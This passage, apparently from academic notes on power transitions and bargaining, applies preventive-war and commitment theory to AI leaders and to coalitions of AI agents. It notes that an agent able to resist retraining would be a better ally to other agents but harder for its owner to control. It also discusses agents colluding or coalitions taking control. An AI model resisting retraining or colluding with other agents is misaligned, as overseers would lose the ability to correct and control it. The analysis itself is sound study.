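The main objection is that rivals have to see what the leader is doing. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) shows that the threat of preventive war deters large shifts in power when military investment is fully visible. When investment can stay hidden, a state may try to build up its strength before its rivals can react, and they may attack even without conclusive evidence. A secret software improvement inside an existing data center would be harder to spot than a new missile base, so the threat could fail to deter a dangerous project and lead to an attack on a harmless one.

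A rising power could reassure its rivals by accepting limits. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) gives demilitarized zones and abandoned weapons programs as examples. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory let others gain some too. A leader in AI could similarly hand over chips or share its models. Such measures change the future balance of power, so they can reassure rivals when a promise of good behavior would not.

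Limits on force need inspection, and the strictest limits need the most. If two rivals each openly keep 10 units of force and one secretly adds another, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52% when m is 1. If both have disarmed completely, a rival that hides one unit is certain to win. According to the lecture notes, disarmament does not enforce itself even if both sides prefer it. Inspectors may also learn secrets that would help a rival. A cap on chips does not stop the leader's software from improving.

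### Coalitions among AI agents

People often fail to form alliances because they cannot trust one another's promises, but AI agents might be able to check each other's. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents may be able to read one another's source code and make their actions depend on it, which allows commitments that humans cannot make.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If they play once and choose independently, both defect. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that could read the other's. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by changing its program, because the other's program would then defect, leaving it with at most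 1. Both therefore cooperate, even though they play only once.

Real AI agents would find this harder. A different developer's model will not be identical to the agent, and the agent cannot tell from the model's weights what it will do. An agent also has to know that the code it has read is the code that is running. Hadfield and Koh add that an agent's preferences may change during the interaction, because its owner reprograms it or it alters them itself. If the owner can retrain an agent at any time, the agent's commitment is no more reliable than the owner's. An agent that could resist retraining would be a better ally to other agents but harder for its owner to control.

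Copies of one model would form coalitions most easily, and copies with the same owner already act for a single power. Agents with different owners have so far had little more than promises to hold them to an agreement. In Andon Labs' July competition, one of the models that had agreed on a minimum price immediately undercut the others.

If agents could make reliable commitments, they could avoid some of the conflicts in this section. A rising agent could commit to the 55/45 split, and its rival would have no reason to attack. Allies could commit to contributing their share toward stopping a leader. But reliable commitments would also help a majority exclude everyone else.

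Suppose three equally strong agents have $90 to divide, and any two can overpower the third. If A and B agree to take $45 each, C can offer B $50 and keep $40. A, left with nothing, can then offer C $45 to change sides. No agreement between two of them is safe, so each agent has some hope of a share. If agents can bind themselves permanently, the outcome depends on who gets to join the first binding agreement. A and B could leave C with nothing, or all three could agree to take $30 each.

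Better cooperation within groups could also reduce the number of groups that survive. Hirshleifer's model treats each rival as a single decision-maker. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) models groups whose members are tempted to let others do the fighting. In that case, a mixture of fighting and production remains stable even when m is above 1, but fewer groups can coexist as decisiveness rises. Groups of AI agents that could prevent such free-riding would act more like Hirshleifer's single decision-makers, so a decisive contest among them would be more likely to leave one group in control.
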